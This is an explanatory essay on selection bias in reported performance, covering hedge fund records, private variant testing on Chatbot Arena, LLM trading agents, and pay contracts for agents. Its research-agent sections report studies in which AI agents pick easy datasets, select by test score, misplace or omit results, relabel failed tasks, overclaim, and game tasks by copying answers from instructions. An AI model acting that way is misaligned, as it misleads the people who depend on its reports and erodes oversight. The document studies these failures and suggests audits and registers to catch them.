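Researchers usually tried to correct for this by deleting the first 12 or 24 months of every fund's record. Jorion and Schwarz found that 40% of funds had backfilled more than 24 months, and that deleting 24 months lowered the share of backfilled returns by only 28%. The remaining bias also produced false findings. Small, young funds seemed to outperform, probably because funds are small and young in the years they backfill. Expensive funds seemed to outperform because managers with good backfilled returns set higher fees. Fees had little relation to the returns funds earned after joining the database.

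The better correction is to delete a fund's returns from before the date it joined the database. Many databases don't record that date, so Jorion and Schwarz inferred it from the funds' identification numbers, which databases usually assign in order. A fund whose number falls between two others probably joined between them, however far back its returns go.

### Private tests on a public ranking

Developers of AI models can do something close to incubation on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models. Visitors submit a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns these votes into scores, giving more credit for beating strong opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants there at once and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 in early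 2025, before releasing Llama 4.

To see what a developer could gain from this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which made both models and competes on the ranking.

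In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the ranking, disputed the findings. It correctly pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, but a developer who reports the best of many scores benefits from this kind of error. LMArena also estimated that a developer who submitted 50 copies would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and objected to a simulation in which Singh and colleagues had found much larger gains. This objection has some merit, because the simulated gain depends heavily on how much the variants are assumed to differ. Singh and colleagues also report the gain inconsistently, as 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another.

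Different standard errors can explain why the two sides' figures for identical copies differ. LMArena's gain of 11 points from 50 copies implies a standard error of about 5 points per score (11 / 2.25). Singh and colleagues' copies had margins of about 21 points, which implies a standard error nearer 11 if these are the usual 95% intervals. With 27 identical copies, the best score would be about 10 points too high using LMArena's standard error and 22 using Singh and colleagues'. More votes reduce the error, so the benefit of picking the best copy is largest when a score is new and getting the most publicity.

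Meta's variants were presumably not identical, and some may have been better than others. LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* makes this distinction and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a ranking's purpose. A developer that releases the best of 27 variants offers a better product than one that releases a variant at random. But as the programmer Simon Willison objected, the public then can't see how many variants failed, information that would help people judge how good the developer is at building models.

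LMArena, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, Arena marks a score based on votes cast before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes remove the luck from the chosen variant's score, much as Evans's funds lost their advantage once the public could buy them. They don't help if the developer chose a variant that suits Arena's voters better than the developer's own customers. Developers may still test several variants, get the results privately and withdraw. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to a few variants at a time, perhaps three.

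### AI traders over longer periods

Developers of AI trading systems can easily try many versions, because they can replay old prices as often as they like. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 papers on such systems and found none that corrected its results for the number of versions tried. The developers of one system, FinMem, chose its risk setting by looking at which one had earned the most during the test itself. Xu and colleagues picked the papers by hand, so they can't say how common this is in the field.

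FinMem's developers reported that their trading system gained 62% on Tesla shares over six months in 2022 and 2023, when simply holding the shares lost 20%. When Li and colleagues reran the system, it gained 20% with one model and 5% with another. They then built FINSABER, a test that covers two decades, includes companies that later left the stock market, and picks stocks by rules that use only information available at the time.

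| Strategy | Random stocks: yearly return | Random stocks: Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: yearly return | Recent winners: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |

FinAgent, another AI system, earned more than buy-and-hold on stocks that had recently risen but had a lower Sharpe ratio. Both systems did much better on Tesla than on most other stocks, so a developer who tested only Tesla could have reached a very different conclusion. The models may also have memorized some of the price history during training, which should have helped them and makes their poor results more convincing.

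Li and colleagues used models that are now old. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) replayed three recent periods with six models, including some from 2026, though not the strongest. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The test also shows how much a list of survivors can inflate returns. Wang used 56 companies that are large today, and an equal investment in each would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for an S&P 500 fund. An AI agent that picked from this list at random would have seemed to beat the market easily.

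Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. If the results are normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the best of 20 runs would be about 8.6 points better than a typical one. The best and worst models in Wang's 2026 test were 8.7 points apart. A developer could therefore make the worst model look about as good as the best by running it 20 times and publishing only the best run.

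Live trading prevents an agent from using future prices, but it doesn't prevent selection. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) describes an agent that gained 13.5% trading Tesla over about seven weeks while the share price fell by 14.7%. This was the best Tesla result in a public contest. In Li and colleagues' data, Tesla's volatility is about 45% a year, or 17 points over seven weeks, so one of the entrants could easily have gained that much by luck.

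Results for a whole fleet are more informative. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, report on all 3,505 accounts in which their AI agents traded customers' cryptocurrency for three weeks. Only 16.2% of the accounts, about 568, ended in profit, and a less candid company could have truthfully advertised only those. The test was harsh, since the agents traded very speculative tokens and paid a 2.3% fee on every trade. But a second fleet that paid much lower fees and traded mostly with simulated money did no better. In one week, 15% of its agents made money, compared with 53% of ordinary traders on the same exchange. The real gap could be smaller, because the sample included only ordinary traders with between $1,000 and $100,000 in their accounts and so may have left out people who had already lost nearly everything.

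### Retried, abandoned and relabelled tasks

A single firm with one agent can have the same biases in its own records. Suppose a support agent receives 100 tickets and resolves 60. It hands 15 of the others to staff as "out of scope", closes 10 as duplicates and leaves 5 "waiting for the customer". If it counts only the remaining 70 tickets, it reports a success rate of 86%. Staff who resolve 60% of everything they receive would seem 26 points worse, even though the agent also resolved 60% of what it received.

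Some tickets really are duplicates, so a firm can't forbid such labels. But the agent attached them after it knew which tickets it had failed to resolve. Hedge funds do something similar with their past returns. Swedroe's *Revisionary Hedge Fund History* describes a study of more than 12,000 funds by Patton, Ramadorai and Streatfield, who compared successive copies of the same databases. They found that funds routinely revised old figures, some of them 15 years old. A firm that keeps only the current version of its ticket records couldn't detect such changes.

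An agent can backfill its savings log, entering a purchase only after the price has turned out to be low. It can also send five subagents to look for a printer and report only the search that found the biggest discount.

Retries are harder to judge because they're often useful. If each independent attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the agent makes up to three, it completes 93.6% of its tasks, using 1.56 attempts on average. For a program that runs overnight at little cost, 93.6% is the right figure to report. If each failed attempt sends a wrong email to a customer, the firm also needs to know that 40% of attempts fail.

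Retries do more damage when the check for success is unreliable. Suppose a software test wrongly accepts one bad program in ten. An agent that can't write a correct program, but makes up to 20 independent attempts and stops when one passes, will report success 88% of the time. Its report that the program passed is accurate, but the program passed only because the test is flawed. A firm that saw every attempt would be much more suspicious than one that saw only the last.

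### Registers, composites and corrections

The firm can have the agent register each attempt before starting it. This works only if the firm can see that an attempt has begun before anyone knows the result. For example, the firm could require a purchasing agent to get a number from the firm's own system before contacting a seller, and to record what it is buying and what would count as success. If the numbers are sequential, a gap shows that an entry is missing. Jorion and Schwarz similarly used identification numbers to date funds' arrivals. The firm should also keep the original entry, so that the agent can't later relabel a failed purchase as "market research".

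Arena has a partial version of this rule. Once it begins testing a publicly available model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. Arena's rule doesn't apply to unreleased variants, and registration can't cover trials that an agent runs out of the principal's sight. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers log unsuccessful versions, changes made after seeing results, and decisions to stop, but they note that a log can't recover experiments run before it began.

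Investment firms that follow CFA Institute's Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) have to report a *composite*, which combines all the accounts they manage with a similar strategy. Every fee-paying account that a firm has discretion over must be in at least one composite. When a client leaves, the account's past returns stay in the composite. The firm can't move an account to another composite just because the account has done badly. It needs a documented change in the client's instructions or in the definition of the composite.

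A developer of purchasing agents could likewise report the average result for all its customers, including those who cancelled. A single customer can't check this average, because that requires a full list of accounts, including closed ones. An auditor would need to compare the list with records the developer can't easily edit, such as billing records. The average also doesn't protect a buyer who compares many developers. If 1,000 unskilled developers each publish an honest average, about 31 of them will still beat their benchmarks five years running.

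A buyer who knows how many trials took place can correct for them. The *deflated Sharpe ratio*, which Bailey and López de Prado proposed, compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with the one that luck would be expected to give the best of that many trials:

luck threshold = spread of Sharpe ratios across trials × average best of that many draws

deflated score = Φ[(Sharpe ratio − luck threshold) × √(periods − 1) / √(1 − skewness × Sharpe ratio + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × Sharpe ratio²)]

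Φ converts the result into a percentage using the normal distribution. Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis measures how often they are extreme. Suppose a strategy with normally distributed returns has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.3 over 60 months, and the trials were independent and involved no skill.

| Trials | Luck threshold | Deflated score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99% |
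| 5 | 0.15 | 87% |
| 20 | 0.24 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 43% |

A score above 95% conventionally counts as good evidence of skill. The strategy passes easily if it was the only one the developer tried, but fails if it was the best of five. A developer that ran 100 trials but reported only five would double its score, so the correction depends on an accurate register of trials.

Even an honest developer may not know how many trials to count. Twenty nearly identical prompts count as far fewer than 20 independent trials. Xu and colleagues give the example of a developer who tries 12 configurations five times each. The developer is choosing among 12 options when picking the configuration with the best average, but among 60 when picking the best single run. If all the configurations are equally good, the best average exceeds the true mean by about 0.7 standard deviations of a single run, and the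 best single run exceeds it by about 2.3.

If a firm can't observe the failed trials, it can still test the chosen agent on new tasks. It doesn't need the earlier results, but it does need to see all the new ones and prevent the agent or its developer from choosing again afterwards. Such a test wouldn't reveal that a developer had discarded 26 variants, but the firm doesn't need to know that to decide whether to buy the remaining one.

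## How AI research agents choose tests and baselines

AI agents that do research decide which datasets to test a new method on, how to score it and which rival methods to compare it with. They then run the experiments and write the paper. This gives them an opportunity to choose tests that favor their method, much as a fund company switching benchmarks can look up which index will make its returns look better. Machine-learning researchers call the rival method a baseline, and it shows what someone could have achieved without the new method.

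### Twenty datasets of hidden difficulty

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) is the most direct test of how AI research agents choose benchmarks and baselines. It examines Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a research task and return a finished paper without human help.

Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle for their test because a system might pick a well-known dataset for its popularity, or might have seen the answers in training. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. They built 20 datasets of these strings, each harder than the last in one respect: a more complicated rule, more kinds of symbol or longer strings.

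Luo and colleagues showed the agent a list of datasets, shuffled for every run. Each dataset had a random five-letter name and a best-known score, which they had set lower for harder datasets. The agent had to pick four and justify the choice, partly by how they suited its "algorithm's strengths". That wording comes close to inviting the agent to pick datasets that make its algorithm look good.

Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and in 79.6% of 927 runs when Luo and colleagues removed the best-known scores. Random choice would pick those four about once in 4,845 tries. Because the list was in random order, this preference for the first four favoured neither easy nor hard datasets. Outside an experiment, though, a person writes the list, and a developer who happened to put the easiest tests at the top would get flattering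 results from an agent like this one.

The AI Scientist v2 behaved differently. It named its datasets explicitly in only about a third of its research plans, but in those plans the best-known scores had a large effect:

| Difficulty of chosen datasets | Scores shown (350 plans) | Scores hidden (308 plans) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
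| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

Without the scores, the system couldn't tell which datasets were easy, so the even spread in the last column isn't evidence of good conduct. With the scores, it strongly favored the easy datasets. The experiment can't show whether it chose datasets for being easy or for having high published scores, because the easy datasets had the high scores by design.

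It's also unclear how much the choice of datasets made the system look better. If the best-known score on a dataset is 95%, a new method can beat it by at most 5 points, while a best-known score of 60% leaves room for 40. An agent trying to report a large improvement would therefore have done better to choose hard datasets. Easy ones help an agent that reports its own accuracy first and the comparison later.

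Both systems also sometimes changed the test they had been given. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the answers at random, so that a score well above 80% or 70%, respectively, would suggest cheating. Neither system used the test answers in training. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs, after using only a sample of the data or making up its own dataset. Its papers sometimes left this out, so a reader would see 100% next to a best-known score of 80% with no sign that the two figures came from different tests.

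Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems deliberately chose flattering measures of accuracy. They gave the systems two equally valid measures, one weighted by shape and the other by colour, and arranged the errors so that one gave a lower score. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one, even when it gave the lower score. When the colour measure came first and gave the lower score, the agent left it out in three of ten runs. That is consistent with choosing a flattering measure, but three runs are weak evidence. The AI Scientist v2 reported something other than these two measures in 16 of 40 runs.

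### Selection by test score

Researchers who train a model normally split their data into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions, and score the chosen version once on the test set. If they use the test set to choose, the chosen version's test score partly reflects luck.

To see whether the two systems followed this rule, Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects, each with five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test sets. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Each system picked a candidate 200 times with the original scores and 200 times with the reversed test scores.

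| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory: original | Agent Laboratory: test reversed | AI Scientist v2: original | AI Scientist v2: test reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 went from never picking the worst candidate to picking it about half the time. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times.

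In real projects the three scores mostly agree, and a complete reversal is an extreme case. The more usual problem is that reporting the best of many attempts makes the score too high, especially when an agent saves time by testing on a small sample. If five independent versions were all 80% accurate, the best score would be about 1.5 points too high on 1,000 test items and 4.7 points too high on 100.

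Each system has a step in which a language model reviews the candidates, including their test results, and favours the most promising. Good test results make an experiment look promising, so this step selects for them even without any intention to flatter. The developers could fix this without a more honest model by hiding the test scores until the system has made its choice. A purchasing agent could go wrong in the same way if it drafted several versions of its report and kept the most impressive, which would often be the one that measured savings from the list price.

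### Newer agents and their baselines

Both systems are now old. In these experiments, The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025. But the problem persists with better models. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by Epoch AI called InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result on each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, and most of the improvement they claimed disappeared when Epoch AI removed the effect of the selection. Their transcripts show that they were aware of the practice, so an innocent explanation is less plausible than for the older systems.

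For a broader picture, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, built 100 tasks from published research in seven fields and had eight AI systems attempt each one. Most of the tasks told the agent what was known and what remained unresolved, and left the method open. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, examined the code, logs and data from all 800 runs as well as the reports, and sorted the failures into 45 kinds. Several of these concern the standard of comparison or what the agent did with it:

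| Failure | What it covers | Runs (of 800) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak baselines | Leaving out strong rival methods, or not testing which part of a method matters | 374 | 46.8% |
| Wrong measure | Choosing a measure that doesn't reflect the aim of the research | 545 | 68.1% |
| Circular testing | Testing a method on data it generated, or relying on an unintended shortcut | 552 | 69.0% |
| Exaggeration | Overstating findings while concealing negative results or failed attempts | 625 | 78.1% |
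| Known flaw left in | Finding a severe flaw during self-review and not fixing it | 660 | 82.5% |

Fei and colleagues call the fourth kind "overclaiming", but they use the word more broadly than OverclaimBench, which counted only false or missing statements about the work the agent had done.

One agent studied whether a simple model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. The arithmetic was right, but the network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation in the data, although the agent had noted that over 60% was typical. In its own review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it then opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

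This is much like "18% saved" on a printer, except that here the agent produced the bad benchmark itself, perhaps unintentionally. An agent that keeps improving its own method but stops working on the competing one as soon as the code runs will end up with a weak comparison and a large lead.

Another agent chose a test that its claim could not realistically fail. It claimed that research combining three technologies was still an emerging field, and said this would be wrong only if more than half the papers combined all three. In its own search, about 0.67% did.

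Thirty of the tasks came with an explicit target, such as a published best score, which left the agent less room to choose its own comparison. Some agents reached the target without doing the assigned work. One was supposed to learn from data how to solve certain equations, but it submitted an exact solution it found in the task's instructions. Fei and colleagues found this kind of gaming, or leaks of test data, in 81 of the 800 runs.

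The rates in the table are probably too high. Fei and colleagues instructed the judge to find 25 to 40 problems in each run, and a program sent back most reviews that had too few, so the judge will find faults in good work too. On 50 runs, its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human experts (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the group of failures that includes weak baselines. They also didn't apply the same process to papers by human researchers, which reviewers often criticize for missing baselines too. The 46.8% therefore suggests that weak baselines are common in agents' work, but it doesn't show that agents are worse than people.

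### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed a test called *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. But submissions failed only 8% of the checks on whether baselines were honest and 5% of those on selective reporting. The 8% figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the much higher figure for weak baselines, since an agent can describe a weak baseline honestly. Submissions failed far more often because the paper didn't match the code (52% of checks) or because the judge couldn't trace the paper's numbers to recorded results (38%).

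Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found came from the agent's own files, though commentators tend to call such failures fabrication. They checked a sample of numbers from 18 submissions against the agent's files. Of the 211 that reported a result, 53 had no proper support. Of these, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six were missing altogether. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misplaced in this way.

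In one paper, a score of 0.9992 for the agent's proposed method came from a run of the baseline. Another gave the result of a single run as the average of three. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57 that matched only a line recording how many seconds a step had taken. Any of these errors can spoil a comparison, even though the agent invented nothing. However, Alfaqeeh and colleagues sorted the errors by type, not by whether they favoured the agent's own method. If the errors helped and hurt that method equally, they would make agents' reports less reliable without making the agents look better on average.

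Newer models did better on the integrity checks. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed on four, compared with none for Opus 5. However, GPT-6 Astra was grading its own papers, which raises a concern about bias. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, it also rated the OpenAI agents' work as the cleanest, but it passed 12 of them, compared with the original judge's six. The ranking of developers may therefore be more reliable than any of the pass rates.

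### Claims the agents withdrew

Some agents have tested their own work much more strictly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took one research question from each of two unpublished papers and gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's work as if for a leading conference.

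They rejected both papers, mainly for poor choices of data and experiments. But Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results, although seven of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agent to cherry-pick. The agents started with more marketable claims but reported negative findings when the evidence went against those claims. In a project on controlling the personas of language models, the agent tested a rival method with the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned its headline claim. The agent in the heating study never ran a similarly fair comparison.

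Both agents reported their results honestly, but a narrow set of tests can make a claim look better supported than it is, whether the claim is positive or negative. The persona agent picked its main personality traits by hand, and in its own final review it called them "the friendliest possible case". The other agent wanted to detect when new data differ from a model's usual data. It tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

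These agents look so much better than the others partly because the studies used different standards. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception, while a paper in *Into the Unknown* could fail for reporting 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. The choice of model can't explain the gap, because Opus 4.8 also took part in that study, and none of its 15 papers passed the integrity checks.

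How the agents' work was reviewed may matter too. Kirgis and colleagues used a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and over many rounds it never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims. In Fei and colleagues' runs, the agent reviewed its own report and didn't have to act on what it found. Persistent outside criticism could well make it harder for an agent to keep a flattering claim, but two research questions are too few to establish that. A rerun of one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in an honest negative result.

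### Audits with and without the logs

A principal usually gets the paper and not the files behind it. Luo and colleagues tested how much an auditor can learn from each. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 projects by the two older systems, 100 with the flaw and 100 without it. They planted the flaws that the systems rarely or never committed on their own. An AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then had to identify the flawed projects.

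| Flaw | Correct with paper alone | Correct with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Poor choice of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor flagged 47% of the flawed projects and 44% of the sound ones. That is little better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. If a fifth of an agent's papers have a given flaw, a flag based on the paper alone raises the chance of that flaw from 20% to 21%, and a clean verdict lowers it to 19%. With the logs and code, a flag raises it to 39% and a clean verdict lowers it to 7%. The logs and code help, but most flags would still be false alarms, so a principal should treat a flag as a reason to look more closely.

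A stronger auditor would probably do better with the logs, but it may not do much better with the paper, because a paper that presents one experiment out of five contains little trace of the other four. Fei and colleagues found a similar advantage for a judge that could open the files and rerun code. That judge found 81% of the failures that human experts had marked, while a model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, found 64%.

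An auditor who has the agent's files can't verify a number in the paper just by searching for it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search accepts between 87% and 95% of unsupported numbers, because most of them appear somewhere in the agent's output. Their program also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct, but it certified only about a third of all the correct numbers. A principal who rejected everything else would therefore discard a lot of sound work. Developers could prevent most unsupported numbers by having software copy results into the report straight from the files.

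A principal who sees only the final report should assume that its comparison may be the best of several, and should ask for the results of every run, including those on datasets and rival methods that the agent dropped. Those records can reveal comparisons that the agent left out of the report but, like the purchasing agent's log, they don't contain results for comparisons that it never ran. Someone has to train a working neural network to find out how it would have done in the heating study.

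## Paying an agent by its measured results

A principal who can't check an agent's comparisons might instead try to offer a payment that only a useful agent would accept. Economists have studied such contracts since the 1970s. When the agent is software, the money goes to its developer, who can respond by retraining the agent, rewriting its instructions or changing which tasks it accepts.

### Luck and bonuses

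In the gold mine example from Rauba and colleagues, hard work raises the chance of the bigger find from one in three to two in three, adding $500 on average. The owner can't watch the miner, so she might offer a bonus for the bigger find. The miner dislikes risk: his utility from money is its square root, and working hard lowers his utility by 10. Rauba and colleagues conclude that a $100 bonus is enough, but this appears to be a mistake. Hard work adds only a one-in-three chance of the bonus, so a third of the bonus's square root must be at least 10, and the bonus must be at least $900. The owner would then pay $600 on average for an improvement worth $500, so she would do better to let him shirk.

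Suppose a second miner, who everyone knows is lazy, digs the same seam. A third of the time the ground is so rich that both miners make the bigger find, and a third of the time it is so poor that neither does. In the remaining third, only a hard worker makes it. The owner can offer the first miner $900 only for making the bigger find when the lazy miner doesn't. The first miner would earn this a third of the time by working hard and never by shirking, so the incentive is the same as before. But the owner now pays $300 on average for the $500 improvement.

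The neighbour's result helps because it separates effort from luck that both miners share. In *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979), any extra information about what the agent did, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, calls this the informativeness principle and states it more exactly: an extra signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what the result already provides. When the agent can either work or shirk, the best contract satisfies

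1 / u′(pay) = λ + μ × [1 − P(result if the agent shirks) / P(result if the agent works)]

Here u′ is the value to the agent of one more dollar, which falls as pay rises. The constant λ depends on the least the agent will accept, and μ on how hard it is to induce effort. Pay is therefore higher when the result is stronger evidence of hard work. A hard worker is twice as likely as a shirker to make a bigger find, but only a hard worker can make a bigger find that the neighbour fails to match.

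The principle also implies that a contract should ignore some information. If a homeowner's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, the size of the loss provides no further evidence about the precautions, so the insurer should charge the same deductible for every burglary.

Holmström warns against applying relative pay everywhere. People who work together may stop helping each other if their pay depends on who does better, or they may collude. Adjusting oil executives' pay fully for the oil price would distort their investment decisions. With AI agents, comparison can also hide errors the agents share. If a firm compares two purchasing agents that run on the same model and both overpay by 4%, neither will look bad.

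### Managers who can trade against their benchmark

Unlike a miner, who can't change how rich the seam is, a fund manager can change how strongly the fund depends on the market. *Does It All Add Up?* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1997) shows that this undermines the usual case for benchmark-linked pay. Suppose a manager learns that shares will probably do no better than safe bonds next year, but will be as risky as ever. Her investors would be better off in bonds. But if her pay depends on her lead over a share index, bonds are the risky choice for her, since she will fall far behind if shares rise. She can protect her pay by holding the index and ignoring what she knows.

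Admati and Pfleiderer estimated that such distortions could destroy 20% to 50% of the value of a manager's information, according to Buell (1996), who described the work for Stanford's business school. They also found that benchmarks were no better than other contracts at making managers work hard or screening out bad ones. Pfleiderer compared the manager to a builder who has bid a fixed price for a house with wood panelling. If the price of wood rises by half, the builder either loses money or skimps on the panelling. Ideally the builder would have to build an identical house for himself. That is impractical for builders but easy for fund managers, who can take a share of the whole portfolio's value.

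Later work is more favourable to benchmarks. Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero (2021), in *Carrot and Stick*, showed that investors can realise nearly all the value of a manager's information if fees rise and fall symmetrically around the appropriate benchmark. Their model includes managers whose appetite for risk differs from their investors', and a well-chosen benchmark can help correct that difference. This is compatible with Admati and Pfleiderer's result, because they mainly criticised the kinds of benchmark that firms commonly use. Investors still have to find the appropriate benchmark, and can't safely leave that choice to the manager.

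A purchasing agent would have a cruder version of the same incentive if its developer earned a share of the "savings" measured from list price. One printer lists at $1,400 and sells for $1,000, while an equally good one lists at $850 and sells for $800. The measured savings are $400 on the first and $50 on the second, so the developer earns eight times as much if the agent buys the first, even though the firm spends $200 more.

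### Buying a good record

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, asked whether any fee could reward skilled managers without also rewarding unskilled ones. Their answer depends on a bet that an unskilled manager can make each year, staking the whole fund on a gamble that beats the benchmark by 11.1% with probability 0.9 and loses everything otherwise. The bet adds nothing on average, since 0.9 × 1.111 ≈ 1, but the manager has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of beating the benchmark five years in a row.

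An earlier version of the paper, *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), shows how to place such a bet. A manager called Oz starts with $100 million and sells about 111 options that each pay $1 million if an event with a 10% chance occurs, such as a very large rise in share prices. He charges the fair price of $100,000 each and puts the resulting $111 million in Treasury bills that pay 4%. Nine times in ten he owes nothing and ends the year with $115.5 million. If the event occurs, he pays the option holders and leaves his investors with $4.5 million. With the usual hedge fund fees of 2% of assets and 20% of excess returns, Oz can expect to earn more than $19 million over five years.

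More generally, a fair bet that multiplies the fund by x relative to the benchmark must succeed with probability 1/x. The chance of imitating a manager who beats the benchmark by a fraction α every year for T years is therefore

probability of an unbroken record = 1 / (1 + α)ᵀ

| Yearly lead over the benchmark | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
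| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reports don't help, because a manager who has to report daily can split the yearly bet into 365 small ones and keep the same chance of an unbroken year.

Foster and Young's theorem concerns contracts in which the fee depends only on returns and is never negative. It assumes that the manager can place fair bets of any size, that the benchmark can be traded, and that investors don't withdraw money early. Under these conditions, an unskilled manager can imitate any series of excess returns with the probability given above. As a share of the fund's expected final value, the imitator's expected fee is at least as high as that of a skilled manager who earns those returns with certainty. In dollars, a manager who imitates a lead of 3% a year for ten years has an expected fee of at least 74% of the skilled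 manager's.

Paying the fee only at the end stops a manager from collecting it for early gains that later disappear, and requiring her to invest in the fund gives her a reason to care about losses, but neither measure keeps imitators out. Suppose the benchmark doubles over ten years and the manager gets a fifth of the fund's final gain above it. Someone who imitates a 3% yearly lead has a 74% chance of collecting almost 14% of the fund's original value and otherwise collects nothing.

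Fines can't deter imitators without driving away skilled managers too. Suppose each manager has to deposit $20 million and forfeits it if the fund collapses. A skilled manager who can beat the benchmark by 50% over the whole contract could have earned an extra $10 million by investing that deposit herself, so she won't accept a fee below $10 million. An imitator has a two-thirds chance of matching her record. At a fee of $10 million, the imitator expects to gain $6.7 million in fees and lose $6.7 million in forfeited deposits. Imitation is therefore profitable at any fee above $10 million, but investors can't offer less without losing the skilled manager. Foster and Young conclude that deferred bonuses and clawbacks won't solve the problem unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategy.

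### Imitation by AI agents

A purchasing agent can make a similar bet. Suppose reliable sellers charge $800 for a printer, while a careless one charges $720 but fails to deliver one order in ten and keeps the money. A delivered printer from either kind of seller costs $800 on average. An agent that always uses the careless seller will report a 10% saving on nine orders out of ten, and has a 59% chance of receiving all of its first five orders.

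The firm will probably find out fairly soon, since the chance of 50 deliveries in a row is only 0.5%. But an agent can hide a risk for much longer when the possible loss is far larger than the value of the task. Suppose a shortcut saves $10 per task and has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking data, which would cost the firm $100,000. The shortcut saves nothing on average, yet the firm has about a 90% chance of seeing 1,000 tasks without a leak.

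Limited liability makes the bet more attractive. A developer who earns a fee for each success and nothing for a failure never has to pay the customer, as in Foster and Young's theorem. The developer pays for the computing used in failed attempts, but the customer may lose much more from a "success" that goes wrong later.

Other assumptions fit AI agents less well. There is no options market for support tickets, so an incompetent agent can't imitate whatever record it likes. It can fake a good record only where a shortcut delays the harm or shifts it to someone else. An agent's log also provides some of the transparency that Foster and Young recommend, because a firm can see which sellers the agent used.

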